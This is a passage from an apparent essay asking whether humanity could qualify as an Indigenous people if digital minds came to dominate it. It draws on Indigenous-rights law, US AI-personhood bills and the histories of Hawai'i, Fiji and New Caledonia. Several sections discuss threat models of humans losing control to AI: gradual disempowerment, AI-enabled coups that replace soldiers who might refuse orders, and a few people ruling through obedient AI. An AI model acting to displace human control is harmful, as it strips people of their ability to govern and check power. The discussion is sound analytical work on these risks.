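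If the world electorate in the three-stage example were a single state, the committee's rule would favour humans. In the late stage they would be 9 per cent of the population, and even those in a farming region where nearly everyone was human would belong to the minority. If today's states survived, the rule could work against humans. Digital minds would probably live where electricity was cheap, so a country with few data centres might remain 99 per cent human. Its people would not be a minority under the rule, even if digital minds abroad owned its ports and set the terms of its trade.

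Digital minds could also change countries much more easily than people can. Suppose a country had 10 million humans and 30 million digital minds, making humans a quarter of the population. If 25 million of the digital minds moved to servers abroad overnight, humans would become two-thirds of the population, but the same digital companies might still run the economy. A government that wanted to avoid obligations to a human minority could arrange such a move before each census. The law would need a rule for deciding where a digital mind lives that doesn't depend only on where its servers are.

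### Humans in the three stages

Humans are in the top left cell of the table in the early stage and probably in the bottom right cell in the late stage. They could pass through either of the other two cells in between.

Humans might lose their majority before they lose power. If the digital population kept growing after the middle stage but still had no vote, 8 billion humans would govern 80 billion digital minds. Humans would be a dominant minority, like white South Africans under apartheid but with about half their share of the population. If digital minds have interests that matter, it is hard to see how humans could justify this arrangement for long. Humans could not claim to be non-dominant while it lasted.

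Humans might instead lose control first. In the middle stage, humans choose every government, but digital minds can own property and earn money. If each digital mind earned ten times as much as the average human, digital minds would receive 91 per cent of all income and, under a flat income tax, provide nearly all the government's income tax revenue. Ministers might worry more about digital businesses leaving than about human voters. Humans would then be non-dominant despite being numerous, although election results and censuses would not show this.

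If humans lose control, they would be better off losing it while they are still a majority, because a majority with votes has some chance of winning control back. Indigenous Bolivians did so in December 2005, when Evo Morales, who is Aymara, won the presidency. Humans could do the same only if elections still decided who governs and most humans noticed what they had lost before digital minds got the vote.

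Humans could also keep considerable power as swing voters or as owners of the land under the data centres, even after losing their majority and their monopoly on voting. Indigenous Fijians kept most of their land and much political power after newcomers outnumbered them, unlike Native Hawaiians and the Kanak people of New Caledonia.

### Signs that humans were losing control

Humans could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states, markets and cultures serve people partly because people vote, choose what to buy and protest, and partly because these institutions need people to do the work. If AI did the work more cheaply, institutions would no longer need human workers, and people's votes, purchases and protests would have less influence. Each company or government that replaced people would be acting sensibly by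 its own standards, and those that refused would fall behind. Losing power in one area would then make it harder for people to keep power in others, for example when companies that no longer needed workers lobbied for laws that suited them.

Their argument suggests some signs of non-dominance that are easier to measure than "control" in general. The first is whether humans can still make and change laws. Counting human votes is a start, but it also matters how often policies pass that most humans oppose. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how complex legislation is, because people who need an AI's help to follow a bill have limited control over what they are voting for.

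Ownership is easier to measure but less conclusive as evidence of dominance. White South Africans lost control of the state in 1994 but kept most of their property. In 2017 a government audit found that they owned 72 per cent of the farmland held by individuals. Under President Suharto, Chinese Indonesians owned many of Indonesia's largest companies, but his government closed Chinese-language schools and banned public celebrations of Chinese New Year. In May 1998 rioters in Jakarta looted and burned Chinese-owned shops. Humans could likewise own a great deal but depend on others to enforce their title to it.

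Control of force matters greatly to whether humans are non-dominant. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) observes that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse. In August 1991, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after a Soviet commando unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. One possible test is therefore what share of the police and armed forces would stop working if the humans in them refused an order. If that share were close to zero, humans would have lost an important check on power, even if every general were human.

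The last sign is how far society depends on human work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a future AI economy to states that live on oil revenue. The governments of these states have less reason to educate their people or listen to them, and governments that got their revenue from AI would be in the same position. The comparison isn't perfect, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. But dependence on labour has given influence even to people with no vote. Black South Africans could not elect the parliament that governed them, but the mines and factories needed their labour, and their strikes helped make apartheid unsustainable. If nobody needed human labour, humans would lack even this influence.

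Of these four signs, lawmaking and force are closest to the meaning of non-dominance. Ownership and labour are better understood as sources of influence, which a non-dominant group may have.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, doubted in a published comment on the paper that it was plausible for humans to lose control in this gradual way if developers could cheaply make each AI do what its designers intended. He argued that people with loyal AI advisers could ask how to keep their influence and act on the answer. He was more worried that a few humans would use AI to take power from the rest. The objection is strong where people have both good advisers and something to bargain with, but good advice would not help workers much if no employer needed them.

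There is also some evidence that people give up control willingly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. It found a severe risk in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. However, users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. The study was about individuals, so it doesn't show who controls institutions, but it suggests that people might not object as they lost influence.

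Greenblatt's alternative and the gradual account lead to different results under the Martínez Cobo definition. If a hundred people ruled the world through obedient AI systems, most humans would have no power, but the dominant group would still be human. Humanity as a whole would not be non-dominant, just as Norwegians do not become non-dominant because few of them are government ministers, although particular peoples might well be non-dominant.

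The gradual account does not require AI systems to have minds. Humans could lose control to software that has no interests, and would then be non-dominant although nobody dominated them. Martínez Cobo's 1972 wording would not cover this case, because it required a state that mainly reflected the characteristics of "other segments of the population which are predominant". The final version mentions no predominant group, though its phrase "sectors of society" makes most sense if there is at least one other sector. The 1972 wording would also be hard to apply if digital minds did hold power but kept Danish law and Danish as the language of government. The state would still have largely Danish characteristics, so Danes might have trouble showing that it mainly reflected those of another group.

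### The timing problem

The words "at present" create a problem for groups that can foresee their own loss of power. While humans control the parliaments, courts and armies, they can protect themselves but do not meet the condition of non-dominance. Once they meet it, they depend on others to respect any rights that come with it.

Existing Indigenous peoples have always been non-dominant, and their status has still been worth having. They won recognition from governments that had little to fear from them, with help from courts, churches and sympathetic voters in the dominant population. But the Declaration came 36 years after the UN authorised Martínez Cobo's study, whereas digital minds that doubled in number every year would get from the early stage to the late one in little more than six years. Humans would also need sympathisers among the digital minds, and it is impossible to know whether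 they would have any.

If control passed to digital minds gradually, humans might for a time be weak enough to qualify as non-dominant but still strong enough to insist on their rights, most likely during the middle stage. However, governments and courts would probably disagree about whether humans had lost control, and humans who still held high office would be unreliable judges of their own loss of power.

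Daes's remark about groups that gain power might seem to imply that a people could become Indigenous before it loses power. If a people can remain Indigenous after it becomes dominant, non-dominance cannot be part of what being Indigenous means. Her view that non-dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient supports this, and so does Bengoa's view.

But the reason behind her remark, that a protection should not be withdrawn because it has worked, applies only to groups that already have the status. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg made the same point in 2013, when the US Supreme Court disabled part of the Voting Rights Act. She compared the decision to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet. Humans in the early stage would be asking for a new protection before they needed it. They might be right to want it, but they would have to give evidence that they will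 need it later, and Daes's argument doesn't supply any.

Bolivia shows why her remark is right about groups losing Indigenous status. When Morales took office in 2006, nobody concluded that the Aymara had stopped being Indigenous. In 2011 his government's police broke up a march by lowland Indigenous people against a road through their territory. If an Indigenous president had ended the status of every Indigenous Bolivian, the marchers would have lost theirs when they needed it. Humanity could use the same argument if it lost power, gained Indigenous status and then regained power, because its most powerful members might no longer need protection while others still did.

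Martínez Cobo's 1972 allowance for isolated peoples is more useful for groups newly acquiring indigenous status, because it covered groups that were only formally under an alien state. By analogy, humans could qualify as soon as digital minds gained formal control, even if no harm had occurred yet. Humans would then qualify earlier, but not while they still wrote the laws.

Kingsbury's test would let humans qualify even earlier, since it accepts vulnerability to severe disruption as well as experience of it. But many dominant groups can say they are vulnerable. In 1985 white South Africans had good reason to expect that majority rule would end their control of the state. If that expectation had been enough, they could have claimed Indigenous status while still enforcing apartheid, and the only objection would have been that their ancestors were colonists. Humans would not face that objection,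 but while digital minds had no legal standing, humans would be making the claim against a population they ruled. Requiring non-dominance "at present" prevents this kind of claim, but it also means that humans who wanted protection before they lost power would have to write it into law themselves, under some other name.

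## Whether digital minds meet the criteria themselves

In the early stage of the three-stage example, humans own 1 billion digital minds that have no legal standing. Those minds would be non-dominant by any measure and would seem to need protection far more than the 8 billion humans who wrote the law.

Digital minds would fail the Martínez Cobo definition because it requires continuity with a society that developed on the territory before an invasion. No digital society existed anywhere before humans built the computers for it. A digital mind that spoke Danish would continue a human society, and it would have no ancestral territory to pass on.

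Distinctness is easier to show, since minds that live in computers would probably see themselves as different from humans. But they might not see themselves as one group. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. A digital claim, like the human one, would make most sense for particular communities.

Some of those communities could eventually show continuity. If digital minds settled Mars first and a human government later annexed the settlement, the settlers could meet every condition. On Earth, the invaders could be other digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom think owners might often erase obsolete minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. If a new model took over servers where an older community had lived under its own rules, any survivors would belong to an earlier society that a later one had displaced. The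 billion minds of the early stage would not qualify in either of these ways.

### The tribal category in Convention 169

Digital minds have a better chance of qualifying under the ILO's *Convention concerning Indigenous and Tribal Peoples in Independent Countries* (Convention 169, 1989). A group fits its "tribal" category if the group's conditions are distinct and its own customs or special laws partly govern its status, even if it has no link to an earlier society.

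Digital minds would live in more unusual conditions than any human group. They would need electricity instead of food, might think far faster, and could face deletion when a better model came out. Almost any decision humans made about their status would also produce special laws, whether a statute denying them personhood or a well-meant limit on how often they may copy themselves. Humans in the early stage have neither feature, because they make up the whole national community and live under its ordinary law. On the wording alone, digital minds therefore come closer to being tribal than humans do. That could change in the late stage if a digital parliament kept a separate legal code for humans.

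The Convention's wording makes it hard for digital minds to qualify. It applies to "peoples", and although Article 1 adds that the word implies nothing about rights under international law, the rest of the text is written with human beings in mind. Article 3, for example, guarantees "human rights" to male and female members. A tribal people must also differ from "other sections of the national community", which suggests that it is itself a section of that community, as digital minds are not if they are property.

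The Convention makes self-identification a fundamental criterion, but a manufacturer could train a billion digital minds to call themselves a tribe, or train them never to do so. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent does not reliably protect AIs, even very capable ones, partly because their makers can engineer it. The same doubt applies to self-identification.

The most immediate obstacle is that digital minds lack legal personhood. Article 12 requires that the peoples concerned be able to go to court, and Article 14 requires governments to recognise their ownership of land they traditionally occupy. A government can do neither for something its own law treats as property. An advocate for digital minds could answer that Article 12 obliges governments to provide access to the courts, so a government cannot cite the lack of access as a reason to refuse it.

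A loose precedent is the 1879 case of Standing Bear, a Ponca chief whom the US Army arrested after he left Indian Territory to bury his son in Nebraska. The government argued that an Indian was not a person who could challenge his detention in court. Judge Elmer Dundy ruled for Standing Bear, citing Webster's dictionary, whose definition of a person included a self-conscious being as well as a living human being. A digital mind could cite the same definition, but it would have to prove that it was self-conscious, whereas nobody seriously doubted that Standing Bear was.

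Governments would also have strong economic reasons to resist. Article 11 prohibits compulsory personal services, paid or unpaid, except those the law requires of all citizens, so nobody could own a digital mind and force it to work. Article 19 entitles tribal peoples to the same treatment as everyone else in national programmes that provide land, including more land for "any possible increase in their numbers". The number of digital minds could double every year, which the drafters did not have in mind.

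### Laws on AI personhood in late 2026

Since 2022, legislators in twelve US states have introduced bills that deny AI systems personhood, declare them non-conscious or make related provisions, according to *can ai be conscious in ohio*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs.

The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for artificial intelligence, as well as for land, weather, plants and nonhuman animals. It defines legal personhood to include the rights of persons other than individuals, so a Utah court could not give an AI system even the status of a company.

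Tennessee's law instead excludes AI, software programs and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person" in the state code. The bill tracker FastDemocracy records votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6 for the measure, which became law in April 2026. An emulation of a Tennessee woman would presumably be excluded as a software program, even if she remembered growing up in the state.

Other states may follow. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic legislator in Kentucky, was introducing a bill in September to stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

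Supporters of these laws have several motives. In *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), Tennessee House Republicans pointed to attempts to run AI systems as candidates for public office and to companies that had appointed robots as chief executives. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, as saying that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), when the sponsor of a similar bill in Ohio was asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he answered "imago dei", meaning that humans bear the image of God.

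In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI researchers on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV (2026) also held that machines are tools and not persons. He quoted his encyclical of that year, which states that AI systems have no body, do not live through experiences and do not feel joy or pain. In the English text carried by Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, he warned that granting them rights or legal personhood risks "leaving those who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity". The Associated Press, in *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026), reported that he opposed any legal status for machines. His words were slightly more cautious than that, as he described a risk but did not call for a ban.

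The Future of Life Institute, a US organisation that campaigns on AI risk, co-sponsored the meeting. A month later, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the institute's Anthony Aguirre published *The Rights Monster* (2026), a longer case against AI personhood. They distinguish natural persons, who have inalienable rights because of what they are, from juristic persons such as companies, which have rights for convenience. They trace the idea of juristic persons to Pope Innocent IV, who is traditionally credited with explaining in about 1250 how a monastery could have rights without a soul.

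Hoel and Aguirre argue that only a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can feel good or bad would justify natural personhood. They think today's artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even if they were, the swarm-like way they operate would make it the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood. They also oppose juristic personhood, because they expect almost any rights for AI to lead to further rights until humans lose power. Their immediate concern is Delaware, which is exploring a form of company that an AI agent would run alone.

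The worry about liability is reasonable for companies of that kind, since a company with no assets cannot compensate anyone, but it is a weaker reason to deny digital minds natural personhood. Employees are persons, and courts still make employers pay for accidents that employees cause at work. A legislature could likewise make developers liable for what a digital mind did and forbid them to torture it.

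Critics of the state laws mostly object to their permanence. In his Regulatory Review article, Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness. But he cites a survey in which the median estimate among 582 AI researchers was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. None of the laws or bills he examined would expire or require a scientific review. He suggests that legislators renew them every ten years, or reconsider them if a body such as the US National Academies finds that the science has changed. That would keep the protection against evasion of liability, and it seems better than a permanent ban.

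The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenges Utah's law as vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an essay in the California Law Review Online, observes that the states that deny personhood to AI have also declared embryos to be people. Some defenders of the embryo laws rely on what an embryo could become, but AI systems might also become much more like humans.

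They could reply that an embryo develops by itself in the womb, whereas engineers have to rebuild an AI system to improve it. Bostrom and Shulman's account of potential partly supports this reply. They point out that a boulder would not have the potential to be a superintelligence just because someone had the technology to turn it into one. But they think an AI has more potential if it needs less change, and some future systems might need only the removal of a safety limit.

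### Equal status and the charge of supremacy

Shulman and Bostrom propose two principles to guard against unfair discrimination. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. Under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, the same is true if they came into existence in different ways, for example by birth and by copying.

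Leo XIV could accept both principles and still deny rights to today's machines, because he thinks they experience nothing. The Ohio sponsor could not do the same, because if moral status depends on bearing the image of God and only humans bear it, no similarity of experience would be enough to give machines that status.

The second principle is compatible with Indigenous rights, even though those rights can depend on common ancestry, which is a fact about how someone came into existence. The principle concerns moral status, and Indigenous rights do not depend on having a higher moral status. A Sami reindeer herder has some legal rights that other Norwegians lack, but these rights do not imply that her suffering matters more than theirs. Humans could likewise ask for special rights to land or self-government without claiming to be worth more than digital minds.

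Shulman and Bostrom are wary of such requests. They consider the view that a community or a species may favour its own members over equally deserving outsiders, and note that states, for example, give more welfare to their citizens than to poorer foreigners. But people have used similar views to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. They therefore ask whether advocating discrimination between humans and digital minds would be "akin to espousing some doctrine of racial supremacy".

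"Could Humanity Count as an Indigenous People?" leaves open whether digital minds meet the criteria themselves. But it shows that one common defence of favouring humans, that people owe more to members of their own community than to strangers, would not exclude all digital minds. A digital assistant that had worked with a family in Lagos for twenty years would have closer ties to them than a stranger in Peru has, so loyalty to a community would be a reason to include the assistant.

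### Nativist claims to have been there first

Shulman and Bostrom do not discuss movements against immigrants, but their warning applies to such movements too, because they often claim priority. In 1845 Protestants who opposed Catholic immigration to the United States organised a Native American Party. The name referred to people like its members, who mostly descended from British colonists, and not to Indigenous peoples. The party wanted immigrants to wait 21 years for citizenship.

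Myanmar wrote a claim of this kind into its 1982 citizenship law, which favours ethnic groups that settled in the country before 1823, the year before the first war with Britain. The government does not recognise the Rohingya as one of these groups, and most Rohingya have no citizenship. In 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh.

The Sami also say they were there before the Norwegian state, but few people regard them as nativists. One difference is power, since Myanmar's government controlled the army and the citizenship register when it made its claim. Another is that the Sami want to keep their land, language and institutions, which doesn't affect other Norwegians' citizenship, while nativists want to stop newcomers from becoming equal members of society.

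In the early and middle stages, humans would hold all the votes, so they would be in the nativists' position. A request for secure farms and human courts would still resemble the Sami claim, but a demand that digital minds never vote would resemble the Native American Party's.

Defenders of the demand could say that their fears, unlike the nativists', would not be exaggerated. Immigrants never made up more than 15 per cent of the US population in the nineteenth century, while digital minds in the late stage outnumber humans ten to one. This difference supports limits on how many digital minds people create, but it does not show that existing ones deserve fewer rights.

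### Different rules for different capacities

Equal moral status does not always require equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of two patients who matter equally, where a life-saving treatment might go to the younger one, who would benefit more. Digital minds differ from humans in ways that could justify different rules, most importantly in their ability to copy themselves.

For example, suppose a government gives each of 8 billion humans $10,000 a year in welfare. If 80 billion digital minds acquired an equal right to the payment and the budget stayed the same, everyone would get about $909. A digital mind might live comfortably on that, but many humans would starve.

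Shulman and Bostrom test whether a special rule is fair by asking whether humans would accept it for themselves in similar circumstances. They imagine a machine that turns garden waste into a human baby every few minutes. Governments would surely restrict its use, perhaps by making prospective parents post a bond to cover each child's needs. If that would be fair to humans, a similar limit on copying and limits on the votes of copies could be fair to digital minds.

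The test also shows which rules go too far. The risk from copying justifies rules about copying, but if some AI systems turned out to have interests, it would not justify Utah's refusal to grant any AI system any legal rights.

However, governments have often used supposed differences in capacity as an excuse to exclude people. In 1910 Oklahoma adopted a literacy test for voters but exempted anyone whose ancestors could vote on 1 January 1866, when almost no Black Americans could. The state presented the test as a rule about ability, but the exemption let illiterate white men vote because their families had voted first. The US Supreme Court struck it down in 1915.

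A rule about copying would have the same fault if it bound digital minds but exempted humans who later found a way to copy themselves. Denying the vote to all digital minds in the middle stage would also be hard to defend on this ground. Some of them might have lived and paid taxes for decades without ever making a copy. The government could require them to get a permit before copying themselves and still let them vote.

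## Earlier inhabitants outnumbered by newcomers: Hawai'i, Fiji and New Caledonia

Whether newcomers should vote, and after how long, is an old question in the Pacific. In Hawai'i, Fiji and New Caledonia, immigrants and their descendants came to outnumber the earlier inhabitants. These places resemble humanity's case more than most colonies do, because the earlier inhabitants held some real power at one time or another. Hawaiians ran an independent kingdom. Indigenous Fijians kept most of their land and later filled nearly all the posts in the army. The Kanak people of New Caledonia, a French territory, won voting rules that excluded recent arrivals. The courts and scholars writing about these places were not considering digital minds, so the comparisons here are inferences.

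The table gives the earlier inhabitants' share of the population at three censuses. The Hawaiian figures include people of part-Hawaiian descent.

| | Early census | After heavy immigration | Later census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawai'i | 97% (1853) | 45% (1890) | 26% (1900) |
| Fiji | 90% (1881) | 45% (1946) | 57% (2007) |
| New Caledonia | 51% (1956) | 42% (1976) | 41% (2019) |

### The Hawaiian kingdom

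Of the three, Hawai'i is closest to the human case because Hawaiians made the laws under which the newcomers arrived. King Kamehameha III issued a constitution in 1840 that set up a legislature, and in 1848 he began converting land that chiefs had held only as long as the king allowed into private property. From 1850, commoners could claim the plots they farmed, and foreigners could buy land outright. Commoners ended up with fewer than 30,000 acres out of about 4 million.

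The kingdom also invited many of the newcomers. Disease had killed most Hawaiians since Captain Cook's arrival in 1778, and sugar planters wanted workers, so the government helped recruit them from China, Portugal and Japan. Arrivals rose sharply after an 1875 treaty let Hawaiian sugar into the United States duty-free. The number of Hawaiians kept falling, from about 71,000 in 1853 to 41,000 in 1890. The three-stage example leaves out this kind of decline, since its human population never drops below 8 billion.

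Americans and non-Portuguese Europeans, rather than the labourers, took over. In 1890 they made up only about 7 per cent of the population, but they dominated the sugar industry. In 1887 a group of them, backed by a militia called the Honolulu Rifles, forced King Kalākaua to sign a new constitution. It moved most of his powers to a cabinet that he could not dismiss without the legislature's consent. It gave the vote to American and European residents who had never become subjects of the kingdom, and denied it to Asians. Voters for the upper house had to meet a property or income requirement that most Hawaiians could not meet.

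Queen Lili'uokalani tried to replace this constitution in January 1893. A committee of 13 men, mostly lawyers and businessmen of American or European origin, deposed her within days, after the US minister had landed about 160 troops from a warship in the harbour. In 1897 more than 21,000 people, most of them Hawaiian, signed a petition against annexation by the United States. The annexation treaty never won the two-thirds majority it needed in the US Senate. In 1898 Congress annexed the islands by joint resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each house.

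Hawaiians gave foreigners the right to own land in 1850, decades before the 1887 constitution let foreign residents vote. Digital minds in the middle stage of the example similarly have property but no vote. Withholding the vote did not protect the kingdom for long, because the planters could use their wealth and their connections in Washington to get the vote. The 1850 land law probably did more harm than any rule about elections.

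The history also suggests that the most dangerous newcomers need not be the most numerous. If digital minds did most of the work in an economy, their position might be closer to that of the Japanese and Portuguese labourers, with the humans or companies that owned them in the role of the planters.

### *Rice v. Cayetano*

Hawai'i became a US state in 1959. A state constitutional convention in 1978 created the Office of Hawaiian Affairs to manage resources held in trust for Native Hawaiians, who are now about a fifth of the state's people. Only Hawaiians could vote for its trustees, and the law defined a Hawaiian as anyone with an ancestor in the islands in 1778.

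Harold Rice, who was born and raised in Hawai'i, could not vote under this rule, and he sued the governor. He descended from ranchers and missionaries who came in the mid-1800s, according to Rolnick, a legal scholar who has written an alternative judgment in his case. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held, seven to two, that the rule broke the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids denying citizens the vote because of race. The state had argued that it was classifying people by ancestry, not race, but Justice Anthony Kennedy replied that ancestry could be a proxy for race and was one here.

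Hawai'i also compared its rule to the special treatment US law allows for Indian tribes. The US Supreme Court left open whether Congress could treat Native Hawaiians as a tribe. The majority held that even if Congress could, a state could not let only members of one such group vote for its own public officials. Tribes hold elections as separate governments, but the Office of Hawaiian Affairs is a state agency. All registered voters in Hawai'i can now vote for its trustees.

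Pino, in *Colonizing History*, objects that the court left out the history of the office, which existed to serve Native Hawaiians and needed trustees who represented them. The objection is serious, because it is odd for people with no claim on a trust to help choose its trustees. But the state could have avoided some of the difficulty by handing the land to a body outside the state government, as Congress had done with many tribes.

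This distinction would matter to humans who had lost their majority. A state agency for human affairs that let only humans vote could face the same challenge as Hawai'i's. Courts might be more willing to accept a separate human government, such as the assembly speaking for human peoples, especially if they treated it as they have treated the Santa Clara Pueblo.

The Fifteenth Amendment also forbids denying the vote because of a "previous condition of servitude", a phrase that was meant for people freed from slavery after the Civil War. If digital minds became US citizens after a period as property, they could argue that the phrase described them exactly, without proving that they were a race.

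### Land and coups in Fiji

Fiji's principal chiefs ceded their islands to Britain in 1874, hoping for "civilisation and Christianity", a phrase quoted in *Constitution Making in Fiji* (Cottrell and Ghai, 2004). Governor Arthur Gordon, who arrived the next year, stopped the sale of Fijian land. Fijian clans continued to own about 83 per cent of the country, which they could lease out but not sell.

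Gordon also wanted to keep Fijians out of plantation work, so he brought in labourers from India. About 60,000 came between 1879 and 1916, and many stayed when their contracts ended. Meanwhile, measles and other diseases reduced the indigenous population, and by 1946 it was slightly smaller than the Indian one. The policy that protected Fijian villages had also brought in the people who came to outnumber Fijians. Humans who built digital minds to spare themselves work might be outnumbered in a similar way.

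At Fiji's independence in 1970, indigenous Fijians and Indo-Fijians were too close in number for either community to trust the other with a simple majority. *A tale of three constitutions* lists separate representation for each community and entrenched rights to land and culture among the features of Fiji's constitutions. Under the 1970 constitution, each community had 22 of the 52 seats in the lower house. Changes to the main laws on Fijian land also needed the support of six of the eight senators nominated by the Great Council of Chiefs.

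In April 1987 a coalition led by Timoci Bavadra, an indigenous Fijian, won Fiji's election mainly on Indo-Fijian votes. On 14 May Lieutenant-Colonel Sitiveni Rabuka led soldiers into parliament and removed the government, and he staged a second coup in September. The army was almost entirely indigenous. Rabuka's supporters said Fijian land was in danger, but Bavadra's government could not have changed the main land laws without support from the senators chosen by the chiefs.

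Islam, in *Proposed Constitutional Guarantee of Indigenous Governmental Power*, writes that the regime's task after the coups was to write a constitution that would always leave indigenous Fijians in control of the government. The 1990 constitution came close to this by giving them 37 of 70 seats and reserving the office of prime minister for them, although they were still slightly less than half the population. One scholar, replying to reviewers in *Book Review Forum*, called the exclusion of Indo-Fijians from effective power a "form of political apartheid".

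Indigenous Fijians recovered their majority largely because tens of thousands of Indo-Fijians emigrated. The Indo-Fijian share of the population fell from 49 per cent in 1986 to 37 per cent in 2007.

### Carens on which protections are fair

In *Democracy and Respect for Difference* (1992), written soon after Fiji's new constitution came into force, the political philosopher Joseph Carens defends some of the unequal rules that protected indigenous Fijians, including the ban on selling their land. He thinks treating citizens with equal respect can require different rules for different groups when a people's way of life depends on those rules. On this view, an Indo-Fijian who could lease a field but never buy it was not necessarily treated unjustly.

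Carens's defence does not extend to the coups or to guaranteed indigenous control of the government. Indo-Fijians had made their lives in Fiji, where most of them had been born, and they had a claim to take part in its politics as equals. Carens calls his answers tentative and says he is more confident that theories which ignore such questions are inadequate than that his own is adequate.

The comparison with Hawai'i supports his view on land. Hawaiians could sell land to foreigners and lost most of it, while Fijian clans could not sell theirs and still own most of the country. In the middle stage, if digital minds received 91 per cent of all income, they could outbid humans for almost any farm. Each sale might benefit the human seller, but together the sales could leave other humans with nowhere to live. A ban on permanent sales would prevent that without taking away anyone's vote.

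But such a ban has drawbacks for both sides. Fijian owners cannot raise money by selling their land, and the tenants have little security. Under a 1976 law, many Indo-Fijian cane farmers held 30-year leases, and when these began to expire in 1997, thousands of families had to leave farms they had worked for decades. A digital community that rented its site from humans would face the same risk, possibly after many subjective centuries there. Fair lease terms would matter about as much to that community as the ban on sales would to humans.

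Carens's limit would rule out a constitution that reserved a permanent parliamentary majority for 8 billion humans among 80 billion digital citizens, or a human army removing a government because digital voters had elected it. Defenders of humanity could say that a ten-to-one majority is far more threatening than Fiji's near-equal numbers. That is a reason to protect land and local institutions more strongly, but not to give humans control of everything else. It might also justify a human veto on laws about land and local institutions, like the one the chiefs' senators had.

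### Fiji's 2013 constitution

Fiji remained unstable after indigenous Fijians were guaranteed political control. By 1997 Rabuka was the elected prime minister and had agreed to a constitution that let people of any ethnicity hold the office. In 1999 Mahendra Chaudhry became the first Indo-Fijian prime minister, and a year later an armed group took him hostage in parliament. In 2006 the head of the army, Frank Bainimarama, overthrew a government led by indigenous Fijians in another coup.

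Bainimarama's government introduced a new constitution in 2013. It ended indigenous Fijians' special political rights, abolished the seats reserved for each community, made the whole country one constituency with proportional representation, and called all citizens Fijians. It kept the ban that Carens defended on permanently selling indigenous land, with an exception for transfers to the state.

Romitesh Kant, who wrote his master's thesis on Fiji's constitutions, agrees that the new constitution turned debate away from race and ethnicity, but he thinks the regime largely wanted to maintain the status quo. Indigenous Fijians were also well over half the population by then, so they risked much less by accepting equal votes than they would have in 1970. Humans in the late stage would not have a majority to protect them in this way.

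### New Caledonia's restricted electorate

France annexed New Caledonia in 1853, used it as a penal colony and confined the Kanak people to reserves. Most Kanaks could not vote until the 1950s, when they were only about half the population. More settlers came during a nickel boom around 1970. In 1972 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, wrote to a colleague that immigration from outside the Pacific could head off Kanak nationalism by creating a new majority.

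In New Caledonia, violence between supporters and opponents of independence in the 1980s ended with an agreement in 1988. The Nouméa Accord of 1998 then promised one or more votes on independence, with a gradual transfer of powers in the meantime. Denise Fisher explains in a piece for the Lowy Institute that independence leaders had insisted on keeping recent arrivals out of local ballots to protect their mainly Indigenous supporters after years of French efforts to outnumber them.

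French settlers excluded by these rules complained to two international bodies. The UN Human Rights Committee decided first, in *Ms. Marie-Hélène Gillot v. France* (2002). The 21 complainants could not vote in the 1998 referendum on the Accord because voters needed ten years' continuous residence. In later referendums on independence, voters would need 20 years' residence or another tie, such as being born in the territory and having their main interests there.

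The committee reasoned that the right to vote is not absolute, and that a state may treat people differently on objective and reasonable grounds for a legitimate purpose. It considered the right to vote together with the right of peoples to self-determination, and found it reasonable to limit a ballot on a territory's future to the people "concerned", meaning those with strong enough ties to the place. These ties did not depend on ethnic origin, since a European could qualify by birth or long residence. Customary civil status, another way to qualify, applied only to Kanaks, but it was not a requirement for voting.

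The committee also found the rules proportionate because the complainants could still vote in French national and municipal elections. The complainants calculated that the 1998 rule had excluded 7.67 per cent of voters. The committee approved such criteria only where a state applied them "strictly and solely" to ballots in a process of self-determination. France accepted that a vote restricted to Kanaks would be inadmissible.

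The complainants suspected that the main Kanak party and the main party of the Caldoches, the long-established European settlers, had made a deal to exclude everyone else. They were probably partly right, since those two parties had negotiated the Accord with France. So the rule protected earlier newcomers as well as the Indigenous population. Harold Rice, whose family had been in Hawai'i for well over a century, would have qualified under rules like New Caledonia's.

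The other case, *Py v. France* (2005), was harder for France. Bruno Py, a law lecturer, moved to Nouméa in 1995 for a university post that required him to live there, but he could not vote for the territory's Congress in 1999. Because the Congress passes laws on matters such as tax and employment and can create criminal offences, the European Court of Human Rights treated it as a legislature, to which the right to free elections applies.

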